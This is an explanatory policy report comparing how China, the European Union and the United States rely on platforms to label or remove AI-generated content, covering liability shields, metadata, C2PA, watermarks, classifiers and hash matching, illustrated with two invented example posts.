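# How Platforms Enforce AI Content Rules in China, the European Union and the United States

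## Why do governments enforce AI content rules through platforms?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video, and viewers now find much of the output hard to tell from recordings of real events. Laws on AI-generated content, also called synthetic content, are meant to limit the resulting harm. Some require a label telling people that the content is AI-generated, while others require someone to remove it. Many of these laws concern deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and would falsely seem authentic.

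Three sets of AI content rules began to apply within a year. China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gave companies until May 2026 to set up a process for removing intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes. In the European Union, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, with four more months for systems already on the market. All three depend, in law or in practice, on platforms, the companies that host and spread users' posts.

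Governments have increasingly aimed their rules on online information at platforms. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) examines 409 laws and policies on false or harmful online information from around the world. Of those adopted before 2016, 38% regulated platforms, compared with 69% of those adopted from 2023 to 2025. The share aimed at individual creators fell from 89% to 65% between the two periods. The dataset covers far more than AI and leaves out US state laws, so it shows only a general trend.

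### Three points of intervention

Two invented posts serve as examples. Post A is a realistic AI video of a mayor taking a bribe. The tool that made it embeds a mark, a machine-readable sign of AI origin, in everything it produces. A private person acting on no one's behalf plays the video, records the screen and uploads the recording. The recording is a new file, so it has none of the original's metadata. Post B is an intimate deepfake, an AI-made nude image of a private person who never agreed to it.

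A law can act on these posts when a tool makes the content, when a platform spreads it, or when someone complains about it.

The AI Act applies mainly when content is made. The provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, must mark the output. The deployer, who uses the system for more than personal purposes, must tell viewers when content is a deepfake. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs what happens once the content is on a platform. Post A shows why the AI Act needs the Digital Services Act. The provider marked the video as the AI Act requires, but a screen recording removed the mark. The uploader probably has no duty to disclose anything, because the AI Act exempts people who act in a purely personal capacity. The video is therefore circulating without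 a label, quite possibly without anyone having broken the AI Act.

Once the video is on a platform, the company can look for signs that it was made with AI, ask the uploader, add a label or show the post to fewer people, all before anyone objects. However, its technical tools are often poor at recognising a recording like Post A.

A complaint comes after some of the damage is done, but it provides information that no inspection of the file could. The person shown in Post B can tell the platform that they did not consent to the image, which software could not detect even if it identified the image as synthetic.

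### Why legislators turn to platforms

The people who post illegal content are hard to prosecute, though they are the obvious ones to hold responsible and legislators do target them. The American statute makes it a crime to publish an intimate deepfake without consent, subject to conditions about harm and intent, with up to two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and up to three if a minor. But there are many posters, they often use accounts without real names, and some live in countries whose police will not help. A prosecution may also end long after other people have copied the image.

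The House Committee on Energy and Commerce argued for the TAKE IT DOWN Act in *House Report 119-82* (2025) on the grounds that victims had few remedies and law enforcement lacked the legal means to pursue offenders. A March 2025 hearing had also shown how hard it was for victims to get images off platforms. The committee added that the prospect of an image staying online permanently makes the trauma worse. Punishing the person who posted it does little about that. Adam Billen, an advocate who works with young victims, told Tech Policy Press that getting the images off the internet matters most to them (*The TAKE IT DOWN Act is Poised to Become Law*).

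When an uploader will not delete a single image from a large service, only the platform can remove it. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency that enforces the removal duty, goes further and says that only platforms "can actually remove" such images. But uploaders can delete their own posts, and the companies that supply a website can bring the whole site down. MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-generated pornography, closed in May 2025 after it lost a critical service provider (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

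Regulating the tools that generate content is attractive because a tool's operator knows for certain, at the moment of creation, that the content is synthetic. But some tools don't mark their output as synthetic. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a freely available model and delete the code that adds the mark, and a person who wants to make something like Post B has good reason to choose such a tool. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the marks tools do add are often easy to remove, and that regulators may struggle to enforce marking across the whole market. They conclude that labelling by platforms will probably remain essential.

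Large platforms are few enough for a regulator to supervise one at a time. The Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, a threshold set at a tenth of Europe's 450 million consumers (Eurojust, 2024). These companies also already have moderators, complaint forms and rulebooks. When Gao and colleagues examined 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025, just over two-thirds had published some policy on AI-generated content, mostly without being legally required to.

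EU law turns this practical advantage into something like a principle. Under the preamble to the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022), requests to deal with illegal content should as a rule go to the service with the "technical and operational ability to act" against the specific item. This is partly to protect lawful material, since a company further from the post may have to block a lot of other content to reach it. The same passage encourages people to settle disputes without involving intermediaries where they can, and it leaves users liable for what they post. The EU therefore turns to platforms because they are able to act, without assuming that they are the most to blame.

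The Chinese government cites public demand, a more political reason. In a statement on the labelling measures, reposted by zgm.cn, the regulator said the public had called for faster legislation, stronger technical supervision and firmer responsibility for platforms. It is hard to know how much weight to give an official account of public demand. Legislators elsewhere make the same underlying complaint, that generative AI helps false information spread.

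Rules enforced through platforms may also be easier to defend in court. Abbas and colleagues found that courts in India and Mongolia had struck down measures that let the government decide what was true. By the end of 2025, no court had invalidated any of the platform-governance instruments in their dataset. A government that gives platforms procedural duties does not have to rule on each contested claim, and judges seem to find that easier to accept. The evidence is thin, because only two measures were struck down and the dataset leaves out the US state deepfake laws being challenged in American courts.

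Platforms have the most power to enforce these rules, but they usually know less about a post than anyone else involved. The toolmaker knows that the content is synthetic, and the uploader of Post A probably does too. The person in Post B knows that the image is false and that they never agreed to it. The platform has only the file. Much of the difficulty in making these laws work comes from relying on platforms despite this lack of information.

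### Three kinds of duty

Legislators have required platforms to label content, remove it when notified, and assess and reduce risk. These duties differ in how they deal with the missing information.

A duty to label requires the platform to decide for itself whether a post is synthetic, using whatever signs the file contains or the uploader volunteers, and then to show viewers a notice. Chinese law separates "explicit" labels, which users can plainly see or hear, from "implicit" ones, which are stored in the file's data and which users do not readily notice. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require both generating services and platforms to verify, disclose and preserve these labels. Labelling is a mild remedy because the video in Post A stays up, and viewers learn that it is not a real recording of a bribe.

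A label would be almost useless for Post B, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing the image. The House committee made the same point when it described the humiliation and depression that follow from fake pictures. Governments therefore use notice and removal, which requires a platform to take content down within a set time after a valid complaint. The limit under the American statute is 48 hours. The complainant gives the platform information it lacks, and the platform can then delete the content. However, nothing happens until somebody complains, and the person in Post B may be the last to find out about the image. Complainants can also be mistaken or lie.

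The duty to assess and reduce risk is the least like an ordinary rule because it does not begin from any particular post. A very large online platform must examine how its design, its recommendation system and its users' behaviour might contribute to harm, including harm to elections, fundamental rights and public health. The preamble to the Digital Services Act suggests that platforms consider how severe, probable and reversible the harm is and how many people it might affect. The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The Act lists marking deepfakes prominently as one such measure, though Rijsbosch and colleagues stress that it remains an option and that the Commission's guidance turns it into an expectation. This approach can cover lawful but misleading material, which notice and removal for illegal content cannot. However, the duty is vague. If Post A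 runs for a week without a label, that alone does not prove a breach, because the company may have had a sensible system that missed one video.

China relies mainly on labelling. Gao and colleagues describe it as the only country with a nationwide rule requiring labels on every type of AI-generated content that circulates in public. The EU relies mainly on duties to manage risk, which apply to the largest platforms, and on a complaints procedure for illegal content. It leaves the AI Act's labelling duties with the providers and deployers of AI systems. US federal law uses notice and removal, but only for intimate images, and individual states have been passing their own deepfake laws since 2019.

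### What a liability shield does

These duties had to fit around older laws called liability shields, which prevent courts from holding platforms responsible for what their users post. Without a shield, the mayor in Post A could sue both the uploader and the platform for defamation, and anyone with a grievance about any of the billions of posts on a large service could sue the platform too.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Another clause protects the service when it removes, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. The platform is therefore protected whether it leaves Post A up or takes it down.

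This protection generally applies even when a platform knows about the problem. Holmes's *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, cites *Zeran v. America Online* as an influential reading of the statute. Kenneth Zeran had told the company about malicious posts that carried his telephone number, but more appeared, and his claim still failed.

Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims. It bars liability under any state law that is inconsistent with it, and Holmes reports that courts have read this to displace laws that would make services liable for other people's content. Congress can add a new duty by passing another statute, as it did in 2025, but a state legislature that wants to make platforms liable for Post A has to do so in a way that Section 230 does not bar.

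In the European Union, the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act is conditional. A company that stores users' content is not liable for illegal material as long as it does not know about it and, once it does know, acts quickly to remove it or block access. A complaint can give the company that knowledge if it would let a diligent company recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A well-documented complaint about Post B should often meet that standard. Post A is harder because whether a fake video of a politician is defamation or satire depends on national law and on context that the platform may not have. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor content. Platforms may search for illegal material voluntarily, and under Article 7 they do not lose the exemption merely for doing so.

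Both shields protect a platform from liability for its users' wrongs, but not for breaches of its own duties. When the European Commission fines a company under the Digital Services Act, by up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover, the fine is for the company's own failure, such as not assessing a risk properly. The FTC likewise treats a platform's failure to comply reasonably with the removal process as the platform's own unfair or deceptive practice. Legislators have therefore been able to give platforms new duties while leaving the old protection largely in place.

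Both shields also depend on the content coming from someone else, which is becoming less safe to assume now that platforms offer their own AI tools. Section 230 does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. In May 2026 a Munich court held, in a preliminary ruling that Google is appealing, that Google could be directly liable for false statements in its AI-written search summaries. Abbas and colleagues report that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content. If the platform's own generator had made the video in Post A, the company would find it much harder to argue that it was only a host.

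## How does a platform tell that a post was made with AI?

When somebody uploads a video, the platform receives the file, the account details and anything the uploader types or ticks. Its software can look for a mark that the generating tool left in the file. The platform can also ask the uploader whether the video was made with AI, or estimate this from the pictures and sound. If any of these checks suggests AI use, the platform must choose a label or decide that the evidence is too weak for one. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms disclose little about their detection methods, so outsiders do not know the exact order of the checks. Metadata is the obvious place to start because reading it takes very little computation.

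### Reading the metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, such as the date or the camera model. The simplest sign of AI origin is a metadata entry called the Digital Source Type, which is maintained by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. IPTC recommends that image generators set it to "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Other values cover ordinary photographs, and IPTC later added one for pictures that AI has only partly altered, for instance by extending the background. A platform's software reads the entry and compares it with IPTC's list of values. Nothing protects the plain entry, so anyone with a metadata editor can change or delete it.

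China requires its own metadata field, where the generating service must record that the content is synthetic, along with the service's name or code and a number for the item. The field overlaps with the IPTC entry, but a platform has to look for it separately.

C2PA, an industry standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, makes metadata harder to tamper with. Users see it as Content Credentials. The generating tool first writes statements about the file's history, called assertions, such as that an AI model produced the image. It then computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs the fingerprint and the statements with a secret key belonging to the tool's maker. When the file reaches a platform, software called a validator recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature against a list of trusted signers. If someone has changed the picture,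 the fingerprints no longer match. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record to the file's history. Cameras can write these records too, so a platform has to read the record to find out whether AI was used.

Most popular AI tools now add some metadata to their output. Of the ten that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined in September 2026, nine did, and six of those included a C2PA record that a public checker could verify. The tenth, Luma, added only a visible watermark.

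Metadata is easily lost, often by accident. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it can be removed by uploading, downloading or resizing a file, changing its format, or taking a screenshot. The screen recording in Post A also removed it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms themselves often strip metadata after upload. Missing metadata is therefore not evidence that a post is genuine.

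Even intact metadata is useful only if the platform reads the kind that the generator wrote. IPTC (2026) analysed tests that the publication Indicator ran that March, and concluded that Instagram was reading the IPTC entry but not C2PA, while LinkedIn was reading C2PA but not the IPTC entry. Meta's image generator wrote only the IPTC entry, so LinkedIn missed its pictures. Pinterest read both kinds but picked up only OpenAI's C2PA records, because Google was using a different version of the specification. These gaps can close quickly. TikTok missed images from Meta's generator in March, but it labelled the one that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded in September. IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds, which would take toolmakers little effort.

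### What a valid C2PA record proves

A valid record shows who signed a statement about the file and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since, but not that the picture is true. C2PA (2025) states that its credentials involve no judgment about whether the provenance data is "true", and accepts that a record may be incomplete. Suppose someone plays the fake bribe video from Post A on a monitor and films the screen with a camera that signs its recordings. The new file would have a valid record showing that it came from a real camera, even though the bribe is fake. A record of AI use does not show that a picture is misleading either, since an AI-made illustration of a real event may be accurate in every respect that matters.

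A security analysis found that C2PA does not reliably provide even this limited proof. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examined the specifications and several products that implement them. It found that an attacker could replace the timestamp on a record without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. The specifications also let a camera leave some data, such as its location, outside the protected part of the file. The researchers changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved validator displayed the false location without a warning.

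The most worrying example concerns stolen or misused keys. A photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI image as though the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have invalidated such signatures. Months later, one approved validator still reported the image's signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The specifications make checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. Approval depends largely on what a product's maker reports and doesn't include an inspection of the code.

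How much these flaws matter depends on what a platform does with the record. A platform that uses C2PA to find AI content mainly needs honest toolmakers to declare their output, and people who want to deceive gain more from deleting that declaration than from forging one. The researchers also found that some records become unverifiable within months as certificates expire, but this matters less to a platform that reads the record at upload. The flaws would do far more damage if platforms began to treat a camera's signature as proof that footage was real, because a forged signature would then make a fake more convincing. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. The January 2026 version of the specifications includes some of their suggestions, but the April version addresses none of the remaining concerns.

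### Looking for a watermark

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that the generating tool embeds in the pixels or sound. People cannot perceive it, but a detector designed for it can find it. Google's SynthID is the best-known system, and OpenAI now adds it to images alongside C2PA metadata. OpenAI reasons that the two complement each other, because metadata can carry more detail and a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

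Detectors improve a platform's chance of recognising AI images, but they still miss some. In an analysis carried by GDN Online, Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 images from Meta's own generator. The detector recognised all 40 originals but failed on 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might destroy the signal. However, people often crop pictures before reposting them. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, saw Google's detector miss an AI image after someone photographed it on a screen. It also noted that internet users have built tools that they claim can remove Google's SynthID watermark.

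A detected watermark is very strong evidence that content was made with AI. However, OpenAI warns that a positive result from its checking tool does not establish who made the content, whether it is accurate, or whether it is in its proper context. A negative result does not rule out AI origin, because the file may have come from an older model or a tool that does not add watermarks, or compression may have removed the watermark.

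Unlike metadata, a watermark also can't be read directly from the file. The detector has to match the method that embedded the pattern, and companies have a reason to keep that method private, because anyone with free use of a detector can keep editing a file and checking it until the watermark disappears. When TikTok announced its own watermark in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), it presented the secrecy as an advantage, saying that "only we can read" the mark, which makes it harder for others to remove. But the secrecy also means that YouTube can't use the watermark when someone reposts the video there. Meta has its own system too, called Content Seal.

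Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reported that Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 7 October 2026, and that it recognises marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as well as Google's own. People check one file at a time on the website, so a platform that receives millions of uploads needs direct access for its software instead. In May, organisations still had to register with Google for early access of this kind, according to InfoQ (2026). OpenAI has offered direct software access to its own checking tool since July.

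Watermarking also needs toolmakers who are willing to do it, and they may have commercial reasons not to. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies may expect disclosures to put people off using their tools. It cites reports that OpenAI decided in 2024 not to watermark ChatGPT's text, partly because it feared losing users. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act, which suggests that legal pressure can change such decisions.

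### Asking the uploader

Platforms can ask uploaders whether they used AI, regardless of the state of the file, and uploaders often know the answer. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to answer a yes-or-no question about AI use when a video looks realistic. One of its examples, a video of a public figure stealing something they did not steal, is close to Post A. YouTube's rules would therefore require the uploader to disclose the use of AI in the fake bribe video, even though the AI Act probably does not.

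Meta requires a label on photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not on images. TikTok requires one on realistic AI content generally. X lets users label their posts but, as Rijsbosch and colleagues report, does not explicitly require it.

Creator disclosure works well for people with nothing to hide, such as an advertiser who uses AI to add a surfer to a beach. It also identifies content from tools that leave no mark. But it proves only that the uploader made the statement, and a person spreading a fake bribe video presumably won't disclose that it was made with AI. YouTube can punish repeated failures to disclose by removing content or suspending a creator from its revenue-sharing programme. However, it must first discover the omission some other way, and these penalties do little to deter someone using a disposable account.

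### Estimating from the content itself

A classifier is software trained to distinguish AI-made content from other content without relying on a mark or on the uploader. Nvidia's video detector looks for statistical traces that AI generators tend to leave, including unusual patterns in fine detail. It scores each frame and gives an overall probability that the video is synthetic. Nvidia says the traces survive compression and re-encoding. The EBU tried a demonstration version in the summer of 2026 and had mixed results.

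This is the only method that needs nobody's cooperation, so it is the only one left for Post A, where the uploader is dishonest and the screen recording has removed the mark. Its weakness is that it produces only a probability, so the platform has to choose a score above which it will act. A lower threshold catches more AI content but also wrongly flags more genuine recordings.

Even a seemingly accurate classifier can wrongly flag many posts, because most posts are not AI-made. For example, a classifier might catch 95% of AI posts and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If 5% of a million posts were AI-made, it would correctly flag 47,500 of the 50,000 AI posts. It would also wrongly flag 9,500 of the other 950,000, so about one flag in six would be wrong.

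If only 1% of the million posts are AI-made, the classifier correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 AI posts and wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine ones. Slightly more than half of its flags are then wrong, even though its error rates are the same as before. For 99% of the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut the share of genuine posts it wrongly flags from one in 100 to about one in 10,000, while still catching 95% of the AI posts.

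Nobody knows what share of posts are AI-made, and the share varies from one part of a platform to another. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, which found AI content in roughly a quarter of top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. If a quarter of all posts were AI-made, nearly all the flags in this example would be right. But a platform may use its classifier mainly on posts that easier methods have missed. If 5% of a million posts are AI-made and marks and disclosures reveal four-fifths of those, 960,000 posts remain, of which only 10,000 are AI-made. The classifier then makes 9,500 correct flags and 9,500 wrong ones. Better marking would therefore make a larger share of the classifier's flags wrong, because fewer of the posts it checks would be AI-made.

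An error rate like this may be tolerable for automatic labelling if the label is worded tentatively and the creator can have it removed quickly. Even so, a wrong AI label on real footage of police violence takes away much of its value as evidence, and wrong labels have already led to disputes. The same error rate looks much worse for automatic removal, because half the deleted posts would be genuine and nobody could see them while their owners appealed. A more basic objection is that AI origin is rarely a legal reason to remove a post, so even a perfect classifier would not identify the posts that a platform has to take down. It makes more sense to use a high score as a reason for a person to review the post.

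### Choosing a label

The four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied describe their methods quite differently, both in the policies the researchers collected in August 2026 and in other company statements.

| Platform | Marks it says it reads | Does it require creators to disclose? | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Marks from Meta's own tools; "industry-standard" signals | Yes, for photorealistic video and realistic audio | None named |
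| TikTok | Marks from its own tools; C2PA; its own watermark | Yes, for realistic content | "Detection models", not described |
| X | None named | No explicit requirement | None named |
| YouTube | Marks from its own tools; C2PA | Yes, for photorealistic content | Internal system, from May 2026 |

When a video arrives with a C2PA record, TikTok can add its own invisible watermark, so that it will still recognise the video if someone downloads it, strips the metadata and uploads it again. By July 2026 TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026). That total combines every method, including creators' own labels, so it doesn't show how well any one method works.

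YouTube automatically labels a video when the creator has not specified whether they used AI and its software detects "significant photorealistic AI use", according to its announcement *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). The announcement does not explain what the software looks for or give error rates. For photorealistic content, the label appears below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts. For animated or slightly altered content, viewers have to open the full description to find the notice.

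YouTube treats some kinds of evidence as stronger than others. Creators cannot remove a label based on the use of YouTube's own AI tools, on C2PA metadata showing that the content is fully AI-generated, or on a manual review. They can usually remove a label based on the classifier by changing their answer to the question about AI use. This sensibly protects honest creators from false flags, but it also lets dishonest ones easily remove accurate labels unless a member of staff reviews the video.

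Meta puts an "AI info" label on a post if the content carries a signal showing that AI created it. If the signal shows only that AI modified the content, Meta puts the information in a menu that users have to open. This avoids labelling every holiday photograph retouched with an AI tool. But a small edit can change the meaning of a picture. If someone used AI to add an envelope of cash to a real photograph of a mayor, the metadata would correctly record a modification, but most viewers would never see the notice.

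Companies also worry about labelling too much. Markus Reinisch, a Meta policy executive, argued that a growing number of labels and disclosures could overwhelm people (Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). The concern is reasonable, although Meta also has a commercial interest in lighter requirements.

### Finding copies of a reported image

Hash matching finds copies of an image that the platform already knows about, usually because somebody has reported it. It works equally well on photographs and deepfakes, so a match does not show whether the image was made with AI.

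The software reduces each image to a short digital fingerprint, or hash. A simple version shrinks the image to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for the others, producing a string of 64 digits. The platform stores the string for a reported image and compares it with the string for every new upload. If the two differ in only a few places, the images are probably copies of each other. Real systems use more elaborate fingerprints, and for video they can compare a series of frames.

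The hashes used to find copies are meant to keep matching after small alterations, such as saving the image at lower quality or a slightly different size, whereas C2PA's fingerprint is meant to stop matching when anyone alters the file. The copy-finding hashes often still match after a screenshot. Depending on the system, heavy cropping, mirroring, a border or a large caption can prevent a match. A newly generated picture of the same person will normally produce a different hash, however similar it looks.

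Someone has to identify the first image before the platform can search for copies on its own. Companies can share lists of hashes without sharing the images themselves, which is useful when the images are intimate. But a platform that does not use the shared list will not catch copies on its service. If a moderator wrongly removes a lawful picture and adds its hash to the list, the software will also block every later copy.

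Finding copies of a post can help platforms label them as well as remove them. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended that Meta label misleading altered media and every identical copy on its services. Moderators would then need to judge each fake only once.

### Following the two posts through the system

Post A reaches the platform with no metadata. If the generating tool had also added a strong watermark, part of it might have survived the screen recording, and a platform with the right detector might have been able to read it. Otherwise the outcome depends on the classifier. YouTube would label the video if the classifier's score were high enough, and the uploader could then try to remove the label by declaring that they had not used AI. If the mayor complained, YouTube could review the video manually and apply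 a label that the uploader cannot change. The platform could also use matching software to label other copies, though many people may have watched the video by then.

For Post B, detecting AI matters little because the platform needs to know whether the person shown consented. Software might flag the nudity, which would be enough for removal on a platform that bans all nudity. Other platforms need a complaint from the person shown or someone acting for them. Hash matching can then find copies already on the service and block new ones. If the person who made the image generates another, the platform needs a new complaint to start another search.

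## What must Chinese platforms do, and how are they held to it?

China's 2025 labelling measures impose duties on everyone who handles an AI-generated file, from the service that makes it to the person who posts it. Four agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the measures. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), traces the rules back to 2019, when a first regulation required prominent labels on synthetic audio and video. Two later regulations extended the duty, first to recommendation platforms and then to text and images. The 2025 measures set out how to carry it out. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day as the measures and specifies what a label must look like and what a file's metadata must contain.

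### What the generating service must add

Under Article 4, a generating service must put a visible label on output that might confuse or mislead the public. The Standardization Administration of China's standard, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), requires the text label on a picture or video to combine "AI", or the Chinese term for it, with the word for "generated" or "synthesised", and to sit at an edge or corner. The characters' height must be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side, or 54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide. A video must show the label in its opening frames for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

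Article 5 adds an embedded mark, which Qian describes as compulsory whether or not anyone might be misled. The mark goes into China's own metadata field, which has "AIGC" in its name. The field holds the generating service's details and a value from 1 to 3 for how certain the AI origin is, and it has space for the distributing platform's details. Two reserved entries can hold a digital signature that would reveal tampering, but companies do not have to use them. Without a signature, the field is as easy to edit as the plain IPTC entry.

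Article 9 lets a service give users a copy without the visible label if they ask for one, provided that its user agreement makes clear that the user must then do the labelling and that it keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. The embedded mark must stay in the file. Qian found that some companies charge for copies without the visible label. Dreamina, an image and video generator from ByteDance, puts visible labels on free users' output and gives paying users copies without them. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, which serves customers abroad and does not have to follow the Chinese rules, leaves the label out by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

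### What the uploader must declare

Article 10 requires anyone who posts AI-generated content to declare it using the platform's labelling function. Unlike the AI Act, it has no exception for private individuals. It also forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools or services that help others do so.

In May 2026 the CAC made the declaration harder to skip by requiring anyone who uploads a short video to choose one of six tags before the platform publishes it. Five cover fictional or staged scenes, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material and personal opinion. The sixth is "no label needed", which viewers don't see. In CCTV News's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026), reporters from the state broadcaster tried to upload videos to 12 platforms. Ten required a tag, but JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao published the videos without one, although all 12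 companies had been testing the system since March.

A dishonest uploader can choose "no label needed", but that is a false statement, which is probably easier to punish than staying silent.

### How the platform chooses a notice

Article 6 sets out which evidence platforms must check and in what order. The platform first reads the metadata. If it finds no embedded mark there, it relies on the uploader's declaration. If there is no declaration either, it relies on any signs of AI that it has detected itself. It then places a notice beside the post and writes the matching value into the file.

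| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Value in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata stating that the content is AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| No embedded mark, but a declaration from the uploader | It might be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | Nothing | None |

The order does not quite match how reliable each kind of evidence is. Uploaders who generated a video know that it is synthetic, yet declaring this leads only to a notice that it "might be". A visible label that is still legible leads only to "suspected" if the metadata is gone and the uploader has declared nothing. Metadata leads to the firmest notice even though it is easy to forge. If someone wrote the value 1 into the metadata of a genuine recording of a mayor taking a bribe, a platform following Article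 6 would tell viewers that the recording was AI-generated. Article 10 bans such forgery, but Article 6 does not require the platform to check for it.

The platform writes its name or code and its own number for the post along with the value. The standard allows only one such record in each file, so each new platform replaces the previous platform's details. If someone makes a video with ByteDance's Doubao, posts it on Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister app), then downloads and reposts it on Weibo, the file will name Doubao and Weibo but not Douyin.

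Article 6 also has a small gap for reposted files that already carry a 2 or a 3 from an earlier platform. None of the three notices fits such a file, because the "is AI-generated" notice is for metadata that makes the AI origin clear, and the weaker notices are for files with no embedded mark.

### Posts A and B in China

The screen recording in Post A has no metadata, so the platform would move straight to the uploader's declaration. If the uploader declares that the video is AI-generated, the post would get the "might be" notice. If the uploader says nothing, the Chinese system still has an advantage over one that relies on embedded marks alone. A Chinese generator would normally have put a visible label on the opening frames, and the screen recording would copy it. Software could read that label and mark the post as suspected AI. However, the uploader can trim the first two seconds, crop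 the corner or start from an Article 9 copy with no visible label. The platform then has only its classifier. If the classifier finds nothing, the fake bribe video circulates without a notice. The uploader has broken Article 10, but the platform may have done everything that Article 6 requires.

A label would not necessarily keep Post A online. On 30 September 2026 the CAC announced a two-month campaign against fake personas in short videos. Its notice, published in Xinhua's *中央网信办部署开展“清朗·整治短视频虚假人设乱象”专项行动* (2026), warns platforms not to use tags such as "AI-generated" to avoid their separate duty to review content. The police also pursue the people who post such videos. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 cases of online rumours about businesses that the police published in August. One man posted an AI-made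 car crash on Douyin, and another falsely claimed that a company's genuine video was AI-generated. Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. A fake video of an official taking a bribe would presumably get at least as much attention.

The labelling measures would at most add a notice to the nude image in Post B, so other laws matter more. The Deep Synthesis Provisions of 2022 require separate consent from the person whose face or voice is edited, but this rule applies to the editing tool. For the platform, the important law is the Civil Code, which prohibits forging someone's likeness with information technology. Once the person in Post B notifies the platform, it must promptly take necessary measures, such as deleting the image, or share liability for any further harm. The Code doesn't specify a number of hours. China also bans all obscene material,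 so a platform that recognises the image as pornographic must remove it without having to determine whether the person consented, which software cannot do.

It is harder to tell how well this protects victims in practice. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists the cases that the CAC published in September 2026, including AI chat characters with obscene content and accounts that put public figures' faces into kissing videos. None of the cases involved an intimate deepfake of a private person.

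### Why the system relies on metadata

Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC bureau responsible for the technical side of the rules, explained their design in a February 2026 article, which Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) translates in full. Yu's main reasons are cost and the limited technical ability of smaller companies. Yu accepts that watermarks are more robust than metadata but considers them too complex for many small and medium-sized platforms, so they remain optional. Recording every platform that had carried a file would make the file easier to trace but cost more to transmit, store and process, so the file identifies only the last platform.

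These savings weaken the system because a screenshot removes the embedded mark. If a harmful video has spread across several platforms, the metadata in a copy identifies the service that generated it and the most recent platform, but not the platform where it first appeared. Generators must keep logs of what they produce, according to Qian, so investigators might still find the person who made the video if nobody has stripped the metadata. A compulsory watermark would do little good on platforms that could not read it. Yu describes watermarking and getting platforms to recognize each other's marks as areas for further work.

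### Do platforms have to look for unlabelled AI content?

Yu also states that the system does not require platforms to detect AI-generated content, again because many of them have limited capabilities. Other accounts appear to contradict this. According to Inside Privacy (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, platforms must have mechanisms to detect AI content, and Qian writes that they must actively detect it.

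The translation of Article 6 in AGORA mostly supports Yu. Platforms must check the metadata of what users upload, which is a form of screening. But they must add a "suspected" notice only when they detect signs of AI generation, and the article does not require them to search for those signs.

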